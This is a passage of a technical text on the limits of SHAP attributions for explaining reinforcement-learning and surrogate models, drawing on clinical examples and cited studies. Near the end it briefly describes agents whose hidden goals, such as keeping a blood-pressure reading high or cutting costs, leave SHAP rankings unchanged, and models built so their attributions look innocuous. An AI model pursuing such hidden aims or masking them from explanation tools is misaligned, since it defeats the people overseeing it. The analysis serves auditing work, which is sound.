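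Engelhardt and colleagues ran the most thorough test of how background data affects SHAP values for reinforcement-learning agents. They trained one agent for each of six simulated control tasks, with between 8 and 27 features, and applied KernelSHAP directly to the agents. They recorded states from ten episodes, then reduced them to a background of 1, 5, 10, 20, 50, 100 or 1,000 states, either by random sampling or by clustering, which groups similar states and uses the centre of each group. They computed SHAP values for the same 1,000 test states with each background and measured how far these were from the values computed with the largest background. They repeated every run five times.

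With random sampling, the error fell roughly as one over the square root of the background size, so using four times as many states roughly halved it. Clustering usually gave a smaller error. On the fitted curves, the error in the LunarLander task was about 0.046 standard deviations of the action with 100 randomly sampled states and 0.012 with 100 cluster centres. In Ant, the task with the most features, the errors were 0.030 and 0.017. Clustering took seconds or minutes, while computing the SHAP values could take hours.

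Engelhardt and colleagues conclude that even five background states give reasonable accuracy, because the error is then well below the typical spread of the SHAP values. This standard is loose for a ranking, where neighbouring features may differ by much less than that spread. Adding test states doesn't correct background errors either, because every test state is compared with the same background. Suppose the analyst in the treatment example draws 20 background states and gets 14 with low blood pressure instead of the expected 10. Ten have high lactate, as expected, including seven of the 14 with low pressure. The global importance of lactate is then 0.30 and that of pressure 0.25, although the two play identical roles in the agent's rule. About one sample in nine would be at least this unbalanced for pressure.

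The experiment leaves most of the table untested. Each task used one fixed agent and a fixed set of test states, and there was no surrogate to retrain. All the background states for a task came from the same ten episodes. The researchers measured errors in the SHAP values rather than changes in the ranking.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, found less reassuring results for rankings. They used four datasets, several kinds of model and backgrounds of 100 cases, and varied either the seed used to train the model or the seed used to draw the background. In one example, a model confidently refused someone a loan. One run of SHAP ranked the loan amount, existing credit lines and loan duration highest. A second run on the same model and applicant ranked savings, checking account and credit history highest instead. Some of this variation may come from the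 sampling of coalitions, because the seed for it had no effect in their software.

On the two smaller datasets, which had 392 and 988 cases, retraining the model generally caused more disagreement than rerunning SHAP, but on the two with about 45,000 cases, rerunning SHAP generally caused more. This is probably because models trained on plenty of data resemble one another, while a background of 100 cases is equally noisy whatever the size of the dataset. Hwang and colleagues also found that measuring the distance between two sets of SHAP values can hide large changes in rank. They studied explanations of single predictions, and global importance should be steadier because it averages over many states.

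They are also more cautious about clustering, which made repeated runs more alike but could give values far from those computed with the full training data as background. This may be because many of their features are categories, whereas Engelhardt and colleagues' robots have only continuous measurements. An average of several categories may not describe any real person. For a surrogate with many yes/no features, a larger random sample is safer, and TreeSHAP is fast enough to make this practical.

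Variation from the test sample is the easiest to measure, because the analyst can reuse the SHAP values and only average them again. They should resample whole patients or episodes instead of single states. If 50 patients each contribute 20 nearly identical states, the 1,000 states carry about as much information as 50 independent ones, and the true standard error is about 4.5 times what the usual formula gives.

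### Classifiers that match the agent equally well

Many classifiers can fit the same decisions about equally well, and they may use different features. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same event.

Retraining alone can change the explanation. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. But some rankings hardly change. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Football Performance Analysis* (2026) uses data from elite football and reports an average rank correlation between training seeds of 0.990 for random forests and 0.909 for neural networks, where 1 means an identical order. An analyst therefore has to measure stability for the particular surrogate, including when comparing separately trained surrogates, as Lee and colleagues did.

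In *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, Balfaqih and Arief (2026) compared both retrained models and different model families. They used six models and 47 features to predict whether 5,964 medical shipments went by air or by land and sea. They trained each model 100 times and computed SHAP values for the first 20 runs. To score the overlap between two top-five feature lists, they divided the number of shared features by the number that appear in either list. Lists with four features in common score 0.67, and lists with three score 0.43.

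| Comparison | Average top-five overlap |
|---|---|
| Boosted trees, retrained | 0.80 |
| Random forest, retrained | 0.76 |
| Baseline neural network, retrained | 0.38 |
| Different models, each averaged over the 20 runs with SHAP values | 0.44 |

Each retraining also used a new split of the data, a new background and new test cases, so the first three rows combine several sources of variation. The last row is the most worrying for surrogates. All six models were between 83.3% and 86.8% accurate, yet any two typically shared only about three of their top five features. The destination country received much of the credit in logistic regression and the smaller neural networks, while quantity, price and weight received more in the tree models.

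The disagreement seems to reflect real differences between the models. When Balfaqih and Arief replaced a model's top five features with their average values, its predicted probabilities changed by 18.3 percentage points on average, compared with 4.7 for five random features. So SHAP was finding features that each model used, but the models used different ones. If the models were surrogates for one agent, their SHAP values could not all describe that agent correctly.

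The full range of disagreement can be wider than a few retrained models suggest. In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) propose reporting the highest and lowest importance a feature has in any model that predicts nearly as well as a reference model. Their main case resembles a surrogate analysis. They had no access to COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, so they modelled its scores for 3,373 defendants in Florida. They measured importance by shuffling a group of features and dividing the model's error after shuffling by its error before, so a ratio of 1 means the features made no difference.

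Among models with errors up to about 10% above the reference, the ratio for race and sex ranged from 1.00 to 1.56. For age, prior offences and whether the charge was a felony, it ranged from 1.77 to 3.61. The second group therefore mattered more in all of these models. Allowing for sampling error widened the ranges to 1.00–1.73 and 1.62–3.96, which overlap slightly. Applying the result to COMPAS also requires assuming that at least one of these models depends on these features as much as COMPAS does.

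In *Partial Order in Chaos*, Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021) apply this idea to rankings. Their rule is to rank one feature above another only if all the good models agree. They trained five neural networks on artificial data in which two features play symmetrical roles. The second feature ranked above the first in four of the networks and in the average of all five. But the network that disagreed had the second-lowest error, so there was no good reason to ignore it. Their rule therefore leaves the two features unordered, which is correct because their roles are symmetrical.

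They also applied the rule to random forests that predict income, considering every forest that contains at least 798 of 1,000 trained trees. For one person, education ranked first and marital status second in every forest, but the order of age, occupation and working hours varied. Any two of these forests share at least 596 trees, so the top two might well have varied too if the models had been less alike.

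### How the features are encoded

The way an analyst represents each feature in the data can change the SHAP ranking, even if the agent and its decisions stay the same. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, tested this on census data from Virginia. For one person, age was the most important feature in a prediction of income, with a SHAP value of 0.99. When they divided age into 12 bands and replaced the exact age with the median of its band, the same classifier gave age a SHAP value of 0.37, and it dropped to fifth place. When they retrained the classifier on banded ages, age's rank changed by as many as 20 places for some people.

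The choice of categories had similar effects. In data on public health insurance, putting White and Black people into one category brought the importance of race close to zero. Hwang and colleagues warn that a company could use such choices to hide a protected feature from an auditor who sees only the processed data.

The same thing can happen by accident with a surrogate. Suppose an agent gives a vasopressor whenever mean arterial pressure is below 65, but the analyst's table records only whether pressure is below 80. If 30% of states are below 80 and 10% are below 65, the agent gives the drug in only a third of the states below 80. The surrogate has to use other features to predict which third, so lactate or heart rate will get credit for decisions the agent based on the exact pressure. A good default is to use each feature in the form the agent receives, then repeat the analysis with another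 reasonable encoding.

Splitting a feature into several columns can also push it down the ranking. If the table has a yes/no column for each of ten hospital wards, each column may rank low even though the ward matters a lot. As with correlated features, adding the signed SHAP values of the ten columns gives a single importance for the ward.

### Retraining the agent

Reinforcement learning also involves chance, so two agents trained in the same way may earn similar rewards while using different features. To detect this, the analyst can train several agents, fit several surrogates to each, and compare the variation between agents with the variation between surrogates of the same agent. If the importance of heart rate is between 0.05 and 0.07 in every surrogate of one agent and between 0.12 and 0.14 in every surrogate of another, refitting alone probably does not explain the gap. All the surrogates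 should use the same background and test states, because agents that act differently reach different states.

Retraining agents is slow, and Engelhardt and colleagues did it for only one task, Hopper, in which a one-legged robot learns to hop. Hiding any one of the 11 measurements from the original agent made its reward collapse. But when they trained new agents without one of the measurements, the reward was around 3,000 or more in eight of the 11 cases, compared with 3,660 for the original agent. So the original agent depended on measurements that the task didn't strictly require. The researchers did not compare SHAP rankings between agents trained on the same measurements, which would be the direct test.

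A hospital that plans to use one particular agent can ignore variation between retrained agents until the developer updates that agent. The variation matters for more general claims, such as that a training method produces agents that use lactate sensibly. A study of a single agent can't support such a claim, however many surrogates the analyst fits.

### Reporting ranks as intervals

A single ranking hides all this variation. The analyst can show it with the following procedure:

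1. Set aside the test episodes first, so that copies of them can't end up in the training data.
2. Draw a new training set by picking episodes at random, with repeats allowed, until there are as many as before. Fit classifiers from two different families to it, using new seeds and a new column order. Repeat this 25 times to get 50 classifiers.
3. Discard any classifier whose fidelity falls below a level chosen in advance.
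4. For each remaining classifier, draw a new background, resample the test episodes and rank the features by global importance.
5. For each feature, report the range of ranks that covers the middle 90% of the classifiers. For each pair of features, report how often the first came out above the second.
6. Claim an ordering only if it holds in at least 95% of the classifiers from each family.

The two model families should be very different, such as boosted trees and a neural network. SHAP values are faster to compute for a random forest and boosted trees, but those two models may behave similarly.

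This invented example uses three classifiers from each family. The agent decides whether to give a vasopressor, and the numbers are global importances in percentage points.

| Feature | Trees 1 | Trees 2 | Trees 3 | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Average | Ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure | 21 | 19 | 22 | 24 | 20 | 23 | 21.5 | 1 |
| Lactate | 10 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 9 | 7 | 7.8 | 2–5 |
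| Heart rate | 8 | 9 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 9 | 7.7 | 2–5 |
| Urine output | 5 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 6 | 8 | 7.5 | 2–5 |
| Breathing rate | 7 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 10 | 6 | 7.3 | 2–5 |
| Night shift | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.3 | 6 |

Each of the four middle features comes second at least once and fifth at least once, and no two of them keep the same order in all six classifiers. The analyst can claim that blood pressure ranks first, that night shift ranks last, and that the other four are in between in no particular order. A bar chart of the averages would put lactate second, but that does not confirm the prediction of an expert who expected it to rank there.

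Rank intervals alone can make the result look more uncertain than it is. If one feature ranks second, third and fourth in three classifiers while another ranks third, fourth and fifth, their intervals overlap even though the first feature ranks higher in every classifier. The fifth step therefore also compares features in pairs.

Six classifiers are too few for a real study. If two features are equally important and the fits are independent, they have a 1 in 32 chance of coming out in the same order all six times. An agent with 17 features has 136 pairs, so an analyst could easily report several false orderings.

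Laberge and colleagues would require every good model to agree, partly because majority agreement can produce loops in which lactate ranks above heart rate, heart rate above urine output, and urine output above lactate. A 95% threshold makes loops impossible with 17 features. At least one comparison in a loop must fail in every classifier, but 17 comparisons that each fail in at most 5% of classifiers can account for at most 85% of them. Perfect agreement also becomes harder to reach with each classifier the analyst adds, so 95% is a reasonable compromise for randomly refitted surrogates.

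Caraker and colleagues recommend another approach, averaging the importances over many classifiers, and give a formula for the number required, $2.71\,\sigma^2/\Delta^2$, where $\Delta$ is the average gap between two features and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that gap across fits. If the average gap is half the standard deviation and the gap is roughly normally distributed, a single classifier puts the two features in the wrong order 31% of the time. Averaging over 11 classifiers reduces this to about 5%, and averaging over 25 reduces it to less than 1%.

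Averaging gives a steadier ranking, but it can hide disagreement that a reviewer needs to see. In this case, nearly a third of the surrogates contradict the average, and the average doesn't show which surrogates resemble the agent. It is better to publish both the average and the share of surrogates that agree with it.

### Why a stable ranking can still be wrong

Repeating the analysis can't reveal an error that every repetition shares. Suppose the agent responds to lactate, but the analyst's table leaves lactate out and includes whether a doctor recently ordered a blood test. If doctors order the test mainly when they suspect high lactate, every refitted classifier will use the order as a substitute for lactate. The order will rank highly with every seed and in both model families, and more refits will only narrow the interval around the wrong answer. Resampling the episodes doesn't help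 either, because they all come from the same hospital and have the same gap in the records.

SHAP values sometimes stay stable between runs because of the software. If two columns are exact copies and the program always breaks ties in favour of the first, that column will get all the credit in every run. Changing the column order between refits exposes this.

Stability is also a poor guide to which surrogate is best. In Balfaqih and Arief's study, logistic regression had the most stable ranking of all 47 features, with an average rank correlation of 0.917 between runs, compared with 0.76 to 0.79 for the tree models. But it was less accurate, at 84.3% against nearly 87%, and countries received more of the credit than in the tree models. A simple model's explanation may stay the same between runs because the model can't represent the rule that produced the decisions.

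## What the classifier's attributions can say about the agent

Even a stable ranking describes the surrogate classifier, while the reviewer wants to know about the agent. Getting from the ranking to a verdict on the agent takes a chain of four statements:

1. The SHAP values describe the classifier.
2. The classifier chooses the same actions as the agent in the tested states.
3. So the agent relies on the same features as the classifier.
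4. So the agent's reasoning is sensible.

Correctly computed SHAP values describe how the classifier's expected output changes as features become known, which isn't quite the same as how much the classifier relies on them. The analyst can check how closely the classifier matches the agent by measuring fidelity. But a close match doesn't show that the agent uses the same features, because a classifier can match an agent while using different ones. Even if the agent does use sensible features, it may use them for bad reasons, so the SHAP values don't establish that it decides on sensible grounds.

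### Why matching actions don't prove matching reliance

To find out whether an agent relies on a feature in some state, we need to know its action in that state and in a copy where only that feature has changed. A fidelity test covers the original state, but it covers the altered copy only if that state also appears in the test data.

In the treatment example, all eight states occur, so a classifier that matches the agent in every one must rely on the same features. Real agents have far more states. For example, seventeen yes/no features have 131,072 possible combinations, and a test set of 5,000 states covers less than 4% of them. If the features are correlated, many of the altered copies never occur.

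Beechey and colleagues have a driving example that shows the problem. A car passes two junctions. The sign at the first has an arrow pointing right and a distance of 10 miles, and the sign at the second has an arrow pointing left and a distance of 2 miles. One agent follows the arrow and ignores the distance. Another can use either, so it turns right if it sees a right arrow or "10 miles". Both drive exactly the same route, and they differ only when part of the sign is hidden. If only the distance is visible, the first agent picks a direction at random, while the second still turns the right way. Their Shapley values for turning right at the first junction are:

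| Agent | Arrow | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the arrow | 0.5 | 0 |
| Uses either | 0.25 | 0.25 |

As with the exact copies of pressure and lactate, a classifier trained on recordings of these journeys could use either feature or both and have perfect fidelity to both agents. If it used only the distance, interventional SHAP would give all the credit to the distance, which the first agent doesn't use.

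A surrogate's ranking supports only the conclusion that the top-ranked features are enough to predict the agent's actions in familiar states. This makes them good candidates for features the agent relies on.

### Applying SHAP to the policy itself

The analyst can avoid the surrogate by explaining $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability that the agent chooses action $a$ in state $s$. The procedure is the same as before, with the agent in place of the classifier. For the agent that follows the arrow, interventional SHAP gives the correct values of 0.5 for the arrow and 0 for the distance, because the agent turns right whenever the arrow points right, regardless of the distance.

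Computing SHAP values for the agent itself requires running it many times on invented states. With 2,000 sampled coalitions and 100 background states, explaining one decision takes 200,000 runs. That is easy for a small network like Zhang and colleagues' steroid agent. A language-model agent that takes five seconds per decision would need more than eleven days if it handled the states one at a time.

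Surrogates are also the only option when the analyst has an agent's recorded decisions but can't run the agent, as with COMPAS, the proprietary tool for predicting reoffending. Analysts also can't ask doctors to treat 200,000 invented patients, so comparing an agent with doctors, as in Lee and colleagues' sedation study, requires a surrogate for at least the doctors.

### SVERL: behaviour, outcomes and predictions

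An analyst who applies Shapley values directly to an agent still has to decide what to explain. Beechey and colleagues' framework, SVERL (Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning), has three kinds of explanation, which use the same Shapley formula with different coalition values. Let $C$ be the set of known features in the state $s$, and let $s'$ be a state drawn at random from those the agent visits.

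For behaviour, the coalition value is the average probability of the action over visited states that share the known values:

$$v_{\text{behaviour}}(C) = \mathbb{E}\big[\pi(a \mid s') \,\big|\, s'_C = s_C\big]$$

For outcomes, it is the total reward the agent can expect if it has only partial information in this one state:

$$v_{\text{outcome}}(C) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_C}\big[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots \,\big|\, s_0 = s\big]$$

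Here $\mu_C$ is a policy that uses the behaviour probabilities above in state $s$ and matches the agent's normal policy in every other state.

For predictions, it is the average of $\hat V$, an estimate of the total future reward from a state:

$$v_{\text{prediction}}(C) = \mathbb{E}\big[\hat V(s') \,\big|\, s'_C = s_C\big]$$

The 2023 paper by Beechey and colleagues has a small gridworld in which confusing these leads to a wrong answer. The agent moves around a two-by-two grid with a goal above each column. It loses 1 point for each move and earns 10 for reaching a goal, so it can expect 8 points from the lower row and 9 from the upper. The state consists of the coordinates $x$ and $y$, and the best action from every square is to go north.

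Suppose an analyst applies Shapley values to the estimated reward for a square in the lower row. With neither coordinate known, the estimate is 8.5. Learning $y$ lowers it to 8, whether or not $x$ is known, so $y$ gets −0.5 and $x$ gets 0. But the agent would go north whatever it knew, so neither coordinate affects its behaviour or the reward it actually collects.

The driving example shows the difference between behaviour and outcomes. At the first junction, the left and right routes are equally long, so the sign affects which way the car turns but not how well it does. At the second, a wrong turn takes the car off the map and loses the 10 points for arriving. The table shows the three kinds of value, where "behaviour" means the action the agent takes.

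| State and feature | Behaviour | Outcome | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld, lower row, $y$ | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| First junction, arrow | +0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Second junction, arrow | +0.25 | +2.5 | +0.25 |

Many clinical agents score each dose by its expected future reward, and an analyst could easily make the mistake of explaining these scores separately rather than the choice between doses. Suppose an agent gives a low dose a score of 5 and a high dose a score of 4, and subtracts 4 points from both if the patient is severely ill, as half of patients are. The low dose always scores one point higher, so severity never affects the choice. But for a severely ill patient, severity gets a SHAP value of −2 in both scores, and an expert might conclude from this that the agent adjusts the dose to severity. If the analyst explains the difference between the two scores instead, severity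 gets a SHAP value of zero.

Outcome values are appealing because they show whether information helps the agent do well, but they need careful interpretation. In a simulated taxi game, Beechey and colleagues found that the destination had a negative outcome value before the taxi picked up its passenger. An agent that knows the destination but not where the passenger is waiting is more likely to drive to the destination first. The agent acts optimally when it has all its information, so the negative value doesn't mean that it misuses the destination.

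Outcome values also require estimates of the reward under many altered policies. A simulator can supply these, but hospital records usually can't. Lee and colleagues' records contained too little data to evaluate even one policy precisely.

SVERL's standard behaviour values are conditional, so in the driving example they assign 0.25 to both the arrow and the distance, even for the agent that ignores the distance. Beechey and colleagues also allow an interventional version, which suits the relevance claim better. Its main advantage is that it gives zero to unused features, but they argue that this matters less in practice because neural policies tend to use every available feature to some degree.

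### FastSVERL

Exact SVERL values are out of reach for most agents, because the calculation covers every set of features and every state. FastSVERL, the method presented in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, trains neural networks to estimate them. For behaviour, it works as follows:

1. A first network receives states with some features hidden and learns to predict the agent's action probabilities. Many states look identical once features are hidden, so the network minimises its squared error by predicting their average, which is the coalition value.
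2. A second network receives a complete state and outputs the SHAP values of all its features at once. It learns from the same weighted regression as KernelSHAP, but over all states together.
3. If the values don't add up to the correct total, the method divides the difference equally among the features.

Outcome values need an additional network, which learns how much reward the agent collects when it has partial information in the state being explained.

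The researchers tested the method mainly on Mastermind, a game in which the agent guesses a hidden code. In a version with eight features and 53 states, they could compute the exact values for comparison. The mean squared error was below 0.01 for the action probabilities, the expected rewards and the outcome SHAP values. A mean squared error just under 0.01 would still correspond to a typical error of about 0.1, which is large compared with many SHAP values for probabilities. Errors also carried over from one network to the next.

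The method scales well. On grids of different sizes, the amount of training depended mostly on the number of states and very little on the number of features. The largest version of Mastermind had 36 features and at least 280 billion states, and the two networks settled after about 1.2 million and 0.7 million updates. A variant dropped the first network and replaced each average with one randomly drawn matching state. This halved the training time, and the results were as accurate as those based on exact coalition values.

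Another experiment used states recorded earlier in an agent's training, when it followed different policies, to explain the agent. Giving more weight to actions the final policy would likely take reduced the error, but fresh data from the final policy worked better. This problem would be harder for an analyst who had only doctors' records.

In the largest games, nobody could check the SHAP values against exact ones. The researchers point out that a low training error for the second network shows only that it explains the first network's estimates. FastSVERL's networks are therefore surrogates too, so their fidelity is also in question. The analyst can at least spot-check them by computing the values for a few states with a slower method.

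### Which errors remain

Applying SHAP to the policy removes the errors that come from the surrogate, but most of the other problems remain:

| Source of error | SHAP on a surrogate | SHAP on the policy |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier disagrees with the agent | Yes | No |
| The classifier uses a different correlated feature | Yes | No |
| The analyst's table lacks one of the agent's inputs | Yes | No, if the analysis covers every input |
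| Conditional SHAP credits features the model ignores | Yes | Yes |
| Interventional SHAP uses impossible states | Yes | Yes |
| The result depends on the background data | Yes | Yes |
| Sampling coalitions adds noise | Not with TreeSHAP | Usually |
| Averages hide rare rules | Yes | Yes |

Direct attribution is therefore better when the analyst can run the agent with little compute. The analyst then doesn't have to draw conclusions about the agent from a classifier, but still has to infer from the attributions which features the agent relies on.

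### When exact values mislead

Even exact SHAP values for the right model can fail to show how it would respond if a feature changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for any method, including SHAP, that meets two conditions. Its attributions must add up to the prediction minus the average prediction, and it must treat each feature separately when the model is a sum of functions of individual features.

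Suppose someone sees a feature's attribution for one case and has to decide between two descriptions of the model, such as "the output rises as this feature increases" and "the output falls". Let the sensitivity and specificity be the guaranteed rates of correct answers when the first and second descriptions are true. If the model could be any member of a rich class, such as neural networks, every rule based on the attribution satisfies

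$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

Flipping a coin gets 0.5 for each, so no such rule has better guarantees than guessing.

For example, suppose an agent's only feature is mean arterial pressure, and patients have pressures of 55, 60, 65 or 90 equally often. The table shows the probability that each of three agents gives a vasopressor.

| Agent | 55 | 60 | 65 | 90 | Average | SHAP value at 60 |
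|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.45 | +0.15 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 | +0.15 |
| Third | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.70 | −0.10 |

For a patient with a pressure of 60, the first two agents have the same SHAP value, although a fall in pressure makes treatment more likely with one and less likely with the other. The first and third agents behave identically near 60, but their SHAP values have opposite signs because they treat patients at 90 differently. A SHAP value compares a prediction with an average, and that average depends on what the model does for very different patients. For the same reason, someone could build a model whose attributions look innocuous whatever it does.

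The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, where SHAP describes the effect of each feature correctly, and it covers only conclusions drawn from a single case. A dependence plot for all four pressures would distinguish the first two agents, because with only one feature the SHAP values trace the whole curve. Ranking features by global importance would not distinguish them, since pressure has a global importance of 0.30 for both.

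The failure also occurs in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three of images. They tested whether SHAP values could show if raising a feature by up to 10% of its range would increase the output, and if the output was sensitive to changes of that size at all. SHAP did about as well as guessing in almost every test. The gradient, which measures the model's slope at the case in question, did much better on some of the tabular datasets but not on the images.

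This seems to conflict with Chen, Janizek and colleagues' loan experiment and Balfaqih and Arief's freight study, in which models responded strongly when their top features changed. But in both studies, the researchers replaced features with their average values, which is close to the comparison SHAP makes. The results are compatible if SHAP values show how a model responds when a typical value replaces a patient's own, but not how it responds to small changes. Clinical questions are often about small changes, such as what the agent would do if the pressure fell by another 5 mm Hg. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend answering such questions by running the model on altered inputs.

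### An irrelevant feature in first place

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, found a different problem, which is that SHAP can give a nonzero value to a feature that is irrelevant to the decision. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values guarantee the decision. In the treatment example, a normal lactate is enough to guarantee that the agent withholds the drug. Pressure is therefore irrelevant for a patient with low pressure and normal lactate, yet its SHAP value is 0.125. Lactate still ranks above pressure in this case.

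In their counterexample, the irrelevant feature comes first. It has four yes/no features, and in medical terms it could work like this. An agent orders a test if the patient is not already being monitored and exactly one of three warning signs is present. All combinations are equally common. Consider an unmonitored patient with no warning signs, for whom the agent orders no test. Adding any one sign would change the decision, but monitoring the patient would not. The SHAP values are:

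| Feature | SHAP value | Could changing it alone change the decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Not monitored | +0.172 | No |
| First sign absent | −0.120 | Yes |
| Second sign absent | −0.120 | Yes |
| Third sign absent | −0.120 | Yes |

Averaging over all 16 states doesn't solve the problem. Changing the monitoring feature alone would change the agent's decision in six states, and changing any one sign alone would also change it in six. But monitoring has a global importance of 0.1875, exactly twice that of each sign.

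Marques-Silva and Huang checked every non-constant function of four yes/no features. In 62% of them, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one state. This happened in about 10% of individual predictions, and an irrelevant feature ranked above all the others in only about 0.2%. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) also describes the opposite error, in which a relevant feature gets a value of zero. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in functions with any number of yes/no features.

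The natural defence of SHAP is that it measures how learning a feature's value changes the expected prediction. For someone who knows nothing else about the patient, learning that there is no monitoring raises the chance of a test from 3/16 to 3/8, and the SHAP value includes this change. The dummy axiom guarantees a zero only for features that never change any coalition value. This defence is mathematically correct, but it doesn't help a reader who assumes that the top feature decided the prediction. Early advocates encouraged that assumption. Marques-Silva and Huang quote Štrumbelj and Kononenko's statement that a feature with "no influence on the prediction" gets a contribution of 0.

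*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) considers two more objections: that the examples are small and artificial, and that Shapley values can be defined in other ways. The first has some merit, because counts over all possible functions don't show how often real classifiers have the problem. The second is stronger, because the fault lies in the coalition value, not in Shapley's formula. If the coalition value is 1 when the known features guarantee the decision and 0 otherwise, then for the same patient each absent sign gets 1/3 and monitoring gets 0.

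The critics have since argued, in *The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025), that Shapley values are worth keeping, and have proposed a new definition of SHAP scores that avoids the flaws. The criticism still applies to today's standard software.

### Why a list of inputs is not an account of reasoning

Even if the analyst has solved all these problems and knows exactly which features the agent relies on, the agent's reasoning could still be almost anything. One hospital agent might use the risk of death to send more nurses to the sickest patients, and another might use it to move nurses away from them to save money. The same feature would rank highest for both agents, even though their aims are opposite. As with the reversed treatment agent, a beeswarm plot would show the difference.

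The signs of SHAP values don't help distinguish agents that have different aims but choose the same actions. Suppose one agent has learned to keep patients alive and another to keep the blood pressure reading above 65. Both give a vasopressor when the pressure falls, so their SHAP values can be identical in every recorded state. Their choices differ when a higher reading no longer helps the patient, for example because the drug is cutting off blood to the gut.

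An agent's goal usually can't appear in a SHAP ranking. A goal that training has built into the network's weights isn't an input, so it has no SHAP value. A language-model agent may receive its goal as text, such as an instruction to keep costs low. But if every recorded state contains the same instruction, replacing it with the one from a background state changes nothing, so its SHAP value is zero even if removing it would change every decision.

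For a similar reason, SHAP values don't show an agent's plans. Suppose two agents withhold fluids from the same patient at noon. One starts a vasopressor at four o'clock, and the other never treats the patient. Their SHAP values at noon can be identical, because these values explain a single action using the features available at that moment.

A classifier can hide the agent's use of memory even when its fidelity is high. Suppose an agent remembers the previous hour and gives a vasopressor only if the pressure has been low for two hours in a row. Pressure is low half the time and stays in the same category from one hour to the next 90% of the time. A classifier that sees only the current pressure will predict treatment whenever it is low, and will match the agent in 95% of states. SHAP gives all the credit to low blood pressure, which any expert would approve. But all the classifier's errors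 occur in the first hour after the pressure falls, when the agent never treats the patient. If the analyst adds the agent's memory as extra features, SHAP can give them credit, but like ReShap's Atari features, they have no explicit meaning for an expert to judge.

People tend to fill these gaps with explanations of their own. Beechey and colleagues write that Shapley values don't reveal "the internal reasoning behind the agent's choices", and their own work illustrates the danger. In 2023, they explained that the taxi's $y$-coordinate contributed more to its performance than its $x$-coordinate because, without $y$, the agent might try to pick up the passenger in the wrong place. In 2025, they reported that they had accidentally swapped the two values. They described the original explanation as "not entirely incorrect", but it covered only some of the ways the features combine.

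The researchers were more careful with Minesweeper, where the agent opens squares on a grid while trying to avoid hidden mines. Some unopened squares that contained mines had negative outcome values, possibly because seeing a square unopened made the agent more likely to open it. To test this, they computed how much each unopened square contributed to the probability that the agent would open that same square. The contributions were positive, as predicted, which the outcome values alone could not have shown.

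## Testing the finding on the agent itself

A SHAP ranking suggests which features an agent relies on, but confirming it requires experiments on the agent. Training more surrogate models often can't confirm the ranking. In *Rule of Thumb* (2026), two random forests mimicked Amazon's product recommendations about equally well, but their SHAP explanations contradicted each other.

### Turning an attribution into a prediction

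An experiment needs a prediction that could turn out false. "Lactate is important to the agent" is too vague, because almost any behaviour would fit it. A testable version is "if the agent relies on lactate, changing a high lactate to a normal one, with everything else fixed, will make it withhold the drug from patients with low blood pressure". The analyst should also predict when the change will have no effect, which in this example is when blood pressure is normal. An agent that treated everyone with high lactate would pass the first test but fail the second.

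Researchers seldom test their interpretations in this way. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) surveyed papers that used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect an agent's output. Of the 46 claims about agents it found in 11 papers, only three came with further experimental evidence. Some claims were untestable, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. The paper recommends that every claim specify the highlighted feature, what the agent has learned about it and the behaviour that should result. This form also works for claims based on SHAP values.

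### Changing one feature

The simplest way to test whether the agent relies on a feature is to change only that feature in many recorded states and run the agent again on each. If the action doesn't change in any of 300 randomly chosen states, the analyst can be 95% confident that this change would alter the action in no more than about 1% of states. For a measured quantity such as lactate, changes of several sizes are worth trying, because a small one may not cross the agent's threshold.

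An agent that chooses its actions partly at random has to be tested with repeated runs. If it gives the drug with probability 0.6 in some state, two runs on that same state will produce different actions 48% of the time. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), which traces failures of language-model agents to particular steps, therefore starts by redrawing a decision with nothing changed, to measure how much the outcome varies by chance. If a normal lactate lowered the probability of treatment from 0.6 to 0.4, about 100 runs with each lactate value would usually be enough to detect the difference.

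As with interventional SHAP, changing one entry can create an impossible patient, such as one with a high norepinephrine dose and a SOFA score of 0. If the agent changes its action only for such patients, it does rely on the feature, but that reliance may never matter in practice. The analyst can change linked features together, for example by removing the norepinephrine and recalculating the SOFA score, but the result then applies to the pair and not to either feature alone.

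A test can also change more than intended. Atrey and colleagues call this a "fat-hand" intervention. Moving a player to another part of a game also changes its distance from every enemy, so a change in the agent's action doesn't show that position itself matters. Similarly, changing a patient's weight could alter every dose that the record expresses per kilogram.

If the analyst can save and restore the whole situation, the same test can measure later consequences. *TRACER* (2026) trains a component that decides how much of each tool's output a language-model agent keeps in its working text. To check the component's attributions, the researchers restarted the agent from saved points and ran it with and without one tool's output kept in full, using the same random seeds. The attributions were informative but imperfect. The predicted and measured effects on later costs had a rank correlation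 of 0.66, and the predicted direction was right 84% of the time.

### Hiding a feature for whole episodes

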